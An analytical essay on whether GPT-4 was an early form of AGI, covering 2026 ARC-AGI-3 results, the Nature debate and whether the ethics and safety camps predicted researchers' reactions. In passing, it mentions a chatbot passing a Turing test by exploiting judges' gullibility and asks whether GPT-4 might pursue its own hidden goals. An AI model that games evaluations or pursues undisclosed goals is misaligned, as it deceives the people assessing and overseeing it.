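ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies on equal terms. OpenAI replied that commercial developers adapt the harness to each model. Both positions are reasonable because the two scores measure different things. The higher score shows what a customer could build with Astra, and nobody would test a person's intelligence by wiping their memory after every move. But it's misleading to compare 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard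 harness, as many news reports did. TNW, which had made the same mistake, pointed out that the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. That is still an enormous improvement for one new model.

A harness built by Nvidia also improved the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to clearing every level. These models' apparent lack of intelligence was therefore partly a lack of memory.

Astra was efficient as well as successful. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public on the games and counted their actions. On 96% of levels, Astra, using OpenAI's harness and maximum reasoning, took fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. It still did not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither.

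### What developers added to the language model

The Sparks team found gaps in GPT-4's planning, memory and ability to learn from experience, and suggested that it might also need something beyond next-word prediction. LeCun had a similar list of what language models lacked, which *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) summarised as including persistent memory, reasoning and planning. His list also included contact with the physical world through sensors and a body, which Bubeck thought an AGI could do without.

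Planning improved most clearly. Reasoning models can try an approach, detect that it fails and switch to another before they answer, whereas GPT-4 could not go back and change the first line of its poem.

Later models also became much better at using tools, which GPT-4 had often used at the wrong time. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, Astra built a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened.

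Memory improved in a less elegant way. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can keep notes when a session becomes too long for the model to take in at once, and can search the earlier parts. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that two years earlier, people would have insisted that models needed to take in extremely long texts. He said that simply writing things down had turned out to go "unreasonably far".

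It is less clear whether this counts as *learning*. The interviewer asked if AGI would require a model that learns continuously, and Brockman answered that whether memories ended up in the model's parameters or in a notebook was a detail. He cared whether the system could adapt to what people need. That seems right for facts and rules, which fit easily into notes. It is less obviously right for skills, since knowing how to play the violin takes more than good notes about it. Marcus's 2023 complaint that developers can't update a language model bit by bit is therefore only partly out of date.

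This history gives Bubeck's team a lot of support. They identified several of the right gaps, and developers narrowed them while keeping the language model. OpenAI describes Astra as the product of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work, which is broadly how it made GPT-4. In April 2026 Brockman told the Big Technology podcast that the debate about how far text models could go was over, and that "it is going to go to AGI" (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). LeCun's description of language models as an off-ramp looks like a poor forecast by comparison.

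The critics can point to the same history. If next-word prediction and greater size had been enough, nobody would have needed to add long reasoning, tools and notebooks. Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. Astra is consistent with that argument, because OpenAI did much more than make GPT-4 bigger.

Marcus also saw Astra's behaviour in the ARC games as support for his long-standing argument that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, which it can update and reason with. Astra's notes looked much like that. In one game it wrote "retract10 to2" as a step in a plan, using shorthand it had invented for the mechanisms on the screen. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on launch day, he called this "extraordinarily vindicating".

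He has a point, but so do his opponents. Astra did use symbols, but ARC Prize says the model produced the notation during play. If a language model can invent a symbolic system when a task requires one, engineers may not have to build it in. Brockman declined to discuss Astra's architecture, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much this relied on specially built components.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't tell how much of GPT-4's design survived in Astra, though the two share a general method and a maker. The shared method is no reason to single out GPT-4, since GPT-3 and GPT-2 are ancestors of Astra too. The case for starting with GPT-4 has to be that it was the first of them with enough breadth. Brockman made roughly this point when he recalled its first week to Stratechery, saying it was the first technology one could ask any question and get "pretty sensible answers".

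The second condition therefore seems to hold if descent means building on the same method, but it would fail if descent meant that GPT-4 already contained everything important and only needed to be made larger.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that the first condition had already come true. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Erika Johnson set out their case for the university. In outline, it goes like this:

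1. General intelligence means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each.
2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability, because no individual person has to meet all of those standards.
3. We should judge machines as we judge each other, by accumulating evidence. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation. Next comes expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary science, which very few people achieve.
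4. The best language models have reached the first two tiers.
5. So if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too.

They answered several objections similarly. They compared models' tendency to make things up to people's false memories. In response to the objection that models have no bodies, they pointed out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They also thought companies had confused matters by demanding profitability or perfect reliability, which we don't demand of a person before calling them intelligent.

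If they are right, "early version" describes GPT-4 quite well. It could hold a conversation and had some expert knowledge, but it was far from winning an olympiad gold medal, so it had reached the first tier and part of the second.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered that Chen's group had confused good results with intelligence. They made three main arguments in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*.

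Quattrociocchi and colleagues began by accusing Chen's group of replacing the original idea of AGI, flexible competence in unfamiliar environments, with success on tests. Tests are easy to game. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, by exploiting the judges' gullibility. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cited medical studies in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions.

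This objection is strong against the lowest tier of evidence. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans, so it had probably learned what judges look for. The objection is weaker against the expert tier, because a system can't solve new olympiad problems just by learning what examiners like.

They also argued that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could do it even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about other things. In a more recent experiment, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers.

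The pigeons are a poor comparison, since they had one skill and Chen's group was arguing from many. The news experiment is better, because it exposed a weakness that matters in practice. Someone who can't tell when the evidence is too thin will eventually make bad decisions. But it doesn't follow that a different process can't be intelligent. Chen's group had openly called this an "alien" kind of intelligence, so the two sides disagree about whether general intelligence has to include good judgement about one's own uncertainty.

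The third argument is that general intelligence ought to have had larger effects by now. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The estimate is weak evidence about intelligence, because productivity also depends on how quickly firms change the way they work. Two of the studies they cite on what AI could do at work are from 2023 and so can't show much about the models of 2026.

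Their remarks on mathematics became outdated fastest. They dismissed AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős partly because some of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Seven months later, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. They also wrote that the systems rely heavily on people to set tasks, evaluate answers and correct mistakes. That was probably still true of most work in September, though Brockman told Stratechery that some of the written guidance OpenAI's staff had painstakingly prepared for its models now made Astra perform worse.

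### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At the press briefing for Astra, Brockman said people might one day ask when somebody first created AGI, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

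He was vaguer in the Stratechery interview, where he said he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is easier to defend than a claim about one model, since people set the threshold in such different places. The vagueness also makes the claim hard to refute, as the word "early" did in 2023. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI uses, said outright that AGI had arrived.

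Sam Altman had dismissed the term days before. In a podcast released on 1 September, according to Sources' *Trailer*, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", as quoted by Information Age. He did not think declaring AGI would matter. Yet he also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close, so he and Brockman disagreed more about the importance of the word than about the models.

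In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying that the term wasn't useful, according to Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term, but he thought it still mattered to OpenAI, which needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

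Walsh confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He was probably right, but odd failures alone don't settle whether a system is generally intelligent. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made the more basic objection that there was no stable definition of AGI to judge Astra by. Her objection counts equally against Brockman's announcement and against any firm claim that Astra isn't AGI.

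OpenAI also altered five figures in its launch post after the launch, according to TNW, which cited Fortune's comparison of saved copies. Astra's reported rate of invented answers on one internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that a few points of variation were normal. The changes don't affect the ARC scores, which ARC Prize published itself.

Marcus had called the Sparks paper a press release, but in his *Hot take* he described Astra as impressive and probably a genuine advance. He did not accept success on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. He wanted to know how robust Astra's world models were, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks whose answers are hard to check. He also complained that enthusiasts had been given an early look but sceptics had not, a complaint similar to his 2023 objection that outsiders couldn't examine GPT-4.

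This time Marcus could also name a result that would count against him. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on ten very different tasks. According to the AGI Society, they agreed that a system completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet completed any of them.

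## How far reactions followed the split between ethics and safety

Marcus was hard to assign to either camp in 2023 too. He dismissed the Sparks paper as firmly as anyone in the ethics camp, and a few days later he signed the safety camp's pause letter. In an essay that spring, he explained that he found the letter "too hypey" about how soon AGI would arrive but signed it despite that objection. If many people reacted like this, it would be a mistake to treat the argument over GPT-4 as a fight between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction.

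### Testing the sorting thesis

The sorting thesis is that a person's camp predicted whether they accepted the claim that GPT-4 was an early AGI. Written as probabilities:

P(accepts the claim, if in the safety camp) > P(accepts the claim, if in the ethics camp)

In a strong version, the left side is close to 1 and the right side is close to 0, so anyone who knew what a person feared most could have guessed their opinion of the paper. A weak version requires only a noticeable gap between the two sides.

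Testing either version requires knowing a person's camp from something other than their reaction to the paper. If Bender counts as in the ethics camp because she dislikes talk of AGI, her dislike of the Sparks paper does not confirm either version. It is better to classify people by what they name as their main concern.

Hanna and Bender's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, in Scientific American, listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and wage theft as real harms. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of people who signed the pause letter, reported that existential risk is the main concern of the Future of Life Institute and its president, Tegmark. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Norvig accepted that AGI had arrived. Agüera y Arcas also warned, with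 the neuroscientists Richards and Lajoie, that a focus on extinction may keep people from dealing with the dangers of AI today (*The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*).

| Respondent | View of the claim | Main concern about AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | Rejected it | Discrimination, exploited workers, polluted information | Scientific American |
| Alex Hanna | Rejected it | The same | Scientific American |
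| Timnit Gebru | Rejected the pause letter's version of it | Harm by companies that escape accountability | Fox Business; DAIR Institute |
| Max Tegmark | His institute cited the paper but did not call GPT-4 an AGI | Loss of control, extinction | The pause letter; Struckman and Kupiec |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Impressed by GPT-4, but did not think it close to AGI | Extinction | His review of the paper |
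| Dan Hendrycks | Scored GPT-4 at 27% of AGI in 2025 | Extinction | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Gary Marcus | Rejected it | Misinformation, reckless companies | Marcus |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | Went further and said AGI was already here | Present disruption, not extinction | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig; Richards and colleagues |
| Alison Gopnik | Doubted that GPT-4 reasoned as people do | None given in her interview | Khaleej Times |
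| Maarten Sap | Called the paper a PR pitch | None given in his interview | Khaleej Times |

The ethics camp fits the thesis, since all three of its members rejected the claim. Hanna and Bender called the paper "junk science" and complained that "AI doomers" were citing it. But Bender and Gebru wrote *Stochastic Parrots* together, and Hanna worked at Gebru's institute and made a podcast with Bender, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. Gebru's place in the table is also based on a joint statement about the pause letter, not on a review of the Sparks paper.

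On the safety camp, the thesis does badly. Tegmark's institute made use of the paper, but Mowshowitz read it closely and hardly changed his mind. Hendrycks stood by the pause letter in 2023 and later gave GPT-4 a score that nobody would call nearly human. (He did so when GPT-5 was already out, which may have made GPT-4 look worse.)

Stuart Russell, whose book is one of the safety camp's standard works, was worried about GPT-4's possible goals rather than the AGI label. He asked Bubeck whether the model had developed internal goals of its own and was acting on them. "We have no idea," Bubeck replied, according to Struckman and Kupiec, who mistakenly describe him as an OpenAI employee at the time. Russell accepted that GPT-4 had only a limited ability to make and carry out complex plans, but he thought it hard to say that later models would share this limit.

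His position makes sense, because people in the safety camp could fear that AGI might come without believing that GPT-4 was an early version of it. The ethics camp had a more direct reason to care about the label, because many of its members thought that such labels were already doing harm.

### The people in neither camp

Marcus, Gopnik, Sap and Talia Ringer all rejected or doubted the claim, and none of them spoke for the ethics camp. Gopnik objected that nobody had shown that GPT-4's text came from anything like human reasoning or common sense. Sap objected to the team's informal method, and Ringer told Wired that the paper went over the top. If people outside both camps rejected the claim about as readily as Bender did, her place in the ethics camp isn't needed to explain why she rejected it.

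Agüera y Arcas is the best counterexample to the thesis. He shares the ethics camp's view that present harms matter more than extinction, and he has researched those harms. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites his work when discussing software that supposedly identifies criminals from photographs. Yet he made a stronger claim about AGI than Microsoft's team did. Hanna and Bender devoted a podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), to his essay and called his claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts".

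Some of the Sparks paper's authors had worked on the ethics camp's problems. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had helped set up the company's committee on AI ethics. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg had helped build LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for working out which facts about a case led a model to its decision, which auditors can use to look for discrimination. The paper also has a chapter on misinformation, bias, lost jobs and the danger of an "AI divide" between people with and without access. The team had GPT-4 write a Socratic dialogue about the misuse of language models.

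Members of the ethics camp often distrust responsible AI work done inside companies, and doing such work doesn't make someone a member. Gebru did this kind of work at Google until 2020. But these careers show that someone can take bias and misinformation seriously and still endorse the claim.

Among the people discussed here, a person's employer predicts whether they accepted the claim at least as well as their membership in the ethics or safety camp does. Those who went furthest in accepting it worked or had worked for Microsoft or Google, and most of those who rejected it worked at universities. That pattern no longer held in 2026, when four university researchers argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived.

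### Public figures and the people who signed

The ten people in the table are a very small sample, and they were included because they were outspoken. A researcher who thought the Sparks paper was interesting but oversold had little reason to publish an essay about it, and reporters had little reason to ask that researcher for comment. Public figures are also under pressure to stay consistent with their known views, so they may be easier to place on the ethics or safety side than their colleagues.

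The pause letter gives some idea of how different the less famous people were. It had more than 1,100 signatures by the night of 28 March 2023, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories, got 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people in person.

Most of those who replied did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because he expected the letter to make an impact. One signatory hadn't read all of it. Almost nobody expected a six-month pause.

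The letter's signatories shared many of the ethics camp's worries, including misinformation, lost jobs, the concentration of power, environmental damage and the exploitation of poorer countries. Chuck Anderson, a computer scientist at Colorado State University who signed the letter, complained about publications "that are not sufficiently reviewed" and give the public a false picture of AI's abilities. Bender could have made the same complaint about the Sparks paper, which the letter cited.

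Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec approached replied, and those with doubts about the letter may have been keener to explain themselves. The study also didn't cover people who refused to sign. But the replies are enough to show that one can't tell from a signature whether someone belonged to the ethics or the safety camp, let alone what they thought of GPT-4.

### What people already believed about language models

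A person's earlier opinion of language models may predict their reaction better than whether they belong to the ethics or safety camp. Bender had argued since before *Stochastic Parrots* that a system trained only on text does not learn what the text means. By 2026 she was arguing that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She thinks it was a marketing term from the start, when John McCarthy and his colleagues used it in a grant proposal for a summer project in 1956. On that view, no test result could show that GPT-4 is an early AGI, because there is no such kind of thing.

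Marcus's doubts go back even further. In an interview with Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, he described an experiment he published in 1998. He trained small neural networks to repeat any number he gave them, but the training examples were all even numbers written in binary (0s and 1s). The networks could repeat some even numbers they hadn't seen, but they failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a final 1. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at filling gaps between their training examples and bad at going beyond them. He had believed this for 25 years when GPT-4 came out, so he was unlikely to see a new kind of mind in it.

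Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, argues in his 2025 book that intelligence *is* prediction, whether in a living thing or a machine, according to an interview with him published by MIT's Poggio Lab. If he is right, a very good predictor of words is an obvious candidate for intelligence. But he may have come to this view partly because of systems like GPT-4, in which case it can't explain why they impressed him.

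Earlier beliefs didn't always determine how researchers reacted to GPT-4. Bubeck, Lee and Eldan all started out doubtful and changed their minds after using GPT-4. One could find out how common this was by collecting what researchers wrote about GPT-3 before 2022 and checking whether it predicts their opinion of GPT-4 better than their membership in the ethics or safety camp does.

### Home disciplines

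People also learn from their fields what counts as evidence. Psychologists often make the same complaint about construct validity that Bender made. Gopnik studies young children, who can't explain how they got an answer, so researchers in her field have to design careful controls. Bubeck and Eldan are mathematicians, and in mathematics a single example is enough to prove that something is possible. One striking drawing of a unicorn would understandably mean more to them than to Gopnik.

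This explanation fits some people well but has many exceptions. Sap and Ringer are computer scientists, as are most of the Delft researchers who asked their field to stop making unscientific claims about AGI. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists the Delft paper with work by Gebru and Émile Torres as research that contests the motives and scientific standing of AGI claims. Linguists also disagree with one another. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* argument that AGI is here, is a linguist like Bender, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* notes.

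A fair test of whether discipline matters would be to show the same conversations with GPT-4 to psychologists, linguists and computer scientists who belong to neither camp. If it does, they should draw different conclusions from the conversations even when they agree about what GPT-4 did.

### Distrust and early access

Marcus put his fear at 6 out of 10 a year before the letter and at 9 in the spring of 2023. He attributed the rise less to advances in the technology than to how people were behaving. He had expected Microsoft to withdraw its Bing chatbot after a disturbing conversation with a *New York Times* journalist, but the company kept it running and limited the length of chats. He thought Microsoft and OpenAI could not be trusted with the technology, and he would not take their word for how intelligent it was.

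Distrust of the companies can't be the whole explanation, because the pause letter expressed it too. The letter described laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" but still relied on Microsoft's and OpenAI's reports of what GPT-4 could do. Hanna and Bender also criticized the definition of AGI by Hendrycks, who runs a non-profit, as harshly as they criticized the companies.

An experiment could measure the effect of distrust directly. Researchers would read the same GPT-4 answers, but half would be told that Microsoft had picked the examples and half that a university had. It would be reasonable for the two groups to differ somewhat, since a seller has a motive to pick the best examples. If they differed just as much over a complete, unselected set of answers, distrust would be affecting more than their judgement of the selection.

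Microsoft's researchers had months of early access to a model that their critics had never used, which could explain why they were so sure. But the people who got the model early mostly worked for companies that wanted it to succeed, and that interest could also explain their confidence. To separate the two explanations, one would need to give an unreleased model to independent sceptics and ask for their opinion before and after they used it. Access can't explain why the Future of Life Institute and Bender disagreed with each other, because neither had taken part in Microsoft's tests.

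### What each camp stood to lose

If people came to believe that GPT-4 was nearly an AGI, the ethics camp could lose attention and money to problems it thought imaginary, and its description of language models as "stochastic parrots" would look wrong. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that the pause letter set priorities that suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. If people instead decided that the models were only parrots, the safety camp's warnings about human-competitive machines would sound foolish.

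Marcus saw interests of this kind on all sides. He thought the *Stochastic Parrots* statement had gone "for blood rather than seeking common ground". He agreed that exploitative practices were an important problem, but objected that the statement made them *the* focus rather than *a* focus. He wrote that nobody would want cancer researchers to belittle people who work on car safety. The security expert Schneier (2023) likewise described factions that talk past each other in coded language, and added that business revenue motivated some and national security others.

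This sort of explanation is easy to overdo. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave four reasons why people were reluctant to accept AGI: sound doubts about how to measure it, loyalty to rival theories, a wish to keep humans special, and fear of the economic consequences. Only the first is a reason to think the claim might be false. The other three explain away disagreement, and a critic could likewise explain away Agüera y Arcas's view by pointing out that he is a vice president at Google.

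Politics may have influenced the wider audience more than the experts. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which all describe language models as machines that merely predict or rearrange words. He traces this view largely to Bender, and says *Stochastic Parrots* has been cited around 8,000 times. That could explain how readers who had never tested GPT-4 formed a firm opinion of it. It doesn't explain Bender's opinion, which she had argued for as a linguist.

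Bender's reaction is little help in choosing between explanations, because nearly all of them predict it. She already doubted language models, came from a field with its own standards of evidence, distrusted the companies, had no early access and stood to lose if people believed the claim. Mowshowitz's reaction is more informative. He fears extinction, and the paper offered him support for the view that AGI was coming soon, but it hardly affected his views, so his interests don't seem to have determined his reaction. This is only one case, but it suggests that earlier beliefs and the evidence itself mattered more than what people stood to gain.

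### Who writes papers with whom

Ethics and safety researchers are separate in their academic work, whether or not they reacted differently to GPT-4. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, and used a language model to discard papers that didn't belong, which left 6,442. They classed authors as safety researchers if their papers matched only safety keywords, as ethics researchers if their papers matched only ethics keywords, and as mixed otherwise.

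Roytburg and Miller then looked at who had written papers together, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of these links were within one community. Their other figures make it possible to work out what this means. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with each other, and ethics researchers 68.2%. So for every link between the two groups, there were about 2.77 links among safety researchers and 2.14 among ethics researchers:

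(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

The sum comes out right only if one ignores every link that involves a mixed author. But mixed authors made up 51% of the network. Among people who work on just one of the two subjects, the separation is real, since pairing them at random would put only about 51% of links within one group. It is misleading, though, to say that four out of five collaborations stay inside one camp, when more than half of the researchers had published on both subjects. (An author can count as mixed after one paper on robustness and another on fairness, so this doesn't make them a bridge between the camps.)

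The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two groups, compared with 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the group labels at random. They take the 58.0% figure as a sign that the connection is fragile, but it mostly reflects a pattern that would appear in any network with a few very well-connected authors.

Co-authorship isn't the same as agreement, and people who never write together may still read each other's work. The study also leaves out preprints, so it would not have counted the Sparks paper or most of the dispute about it. It does suggest why the fields stay apart. Safety researchers complain that the ethics camp's recommendations are too vague to build into a system, and ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction distracts from injustice today. The two camps could have both arguments even if they agreed on how intelligent GPT-4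 was.

Many AI researchers probably worried about the problems raised by both the ethics and safety camps, judging by a survey from late 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 published AI researchers. Their combined answers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, so the typical researcher did not expect AGI soon. Yet between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. More than half also thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality warranted substantial or extreme concern. The survey didn't ask about the Sparks paper or the two camps.

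### A position outside both programmes

By late 2026, some prominent critics of AI hype had come to expect a great deal from the technology. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor exposed weaknesses in GPT-4's exam results and criticised the pause letter for ignoring real risks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argued that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, and so could still transform society. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) puts this idea on a chart, plotting how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as laws, habits and organisations, that slow its effects.

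Many heads of AI companies take AI's power seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think society can be safe only if AI improves more slowly. Others take the opposite position, treating existing professions and institutions as fixed and wanting technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously, and think too few others do.

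Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A sceptic may answer that AI can speed up drug discovery but not clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right but should go on to ask how testing could become faster without becoming unsafe.

The Sparks claim concerns only what a model can do, so it doesn't belong to either the ethics camp or the safety camp. Someone could accept it and still expect hospitals and courts to change slowly. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, which many in the ethics camp would call hype, but they don't adopt the safety camp's programme either. They regard alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want, as one defence among many, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.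 Their priority is to make society better at withstanding harm.

The essay also announces a new research organisation, STABL, so its authors have a reason to describe their corner of the chart as empty, though they admit that others are already there. They are still testing the limits of AI's abilities, and report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for them.
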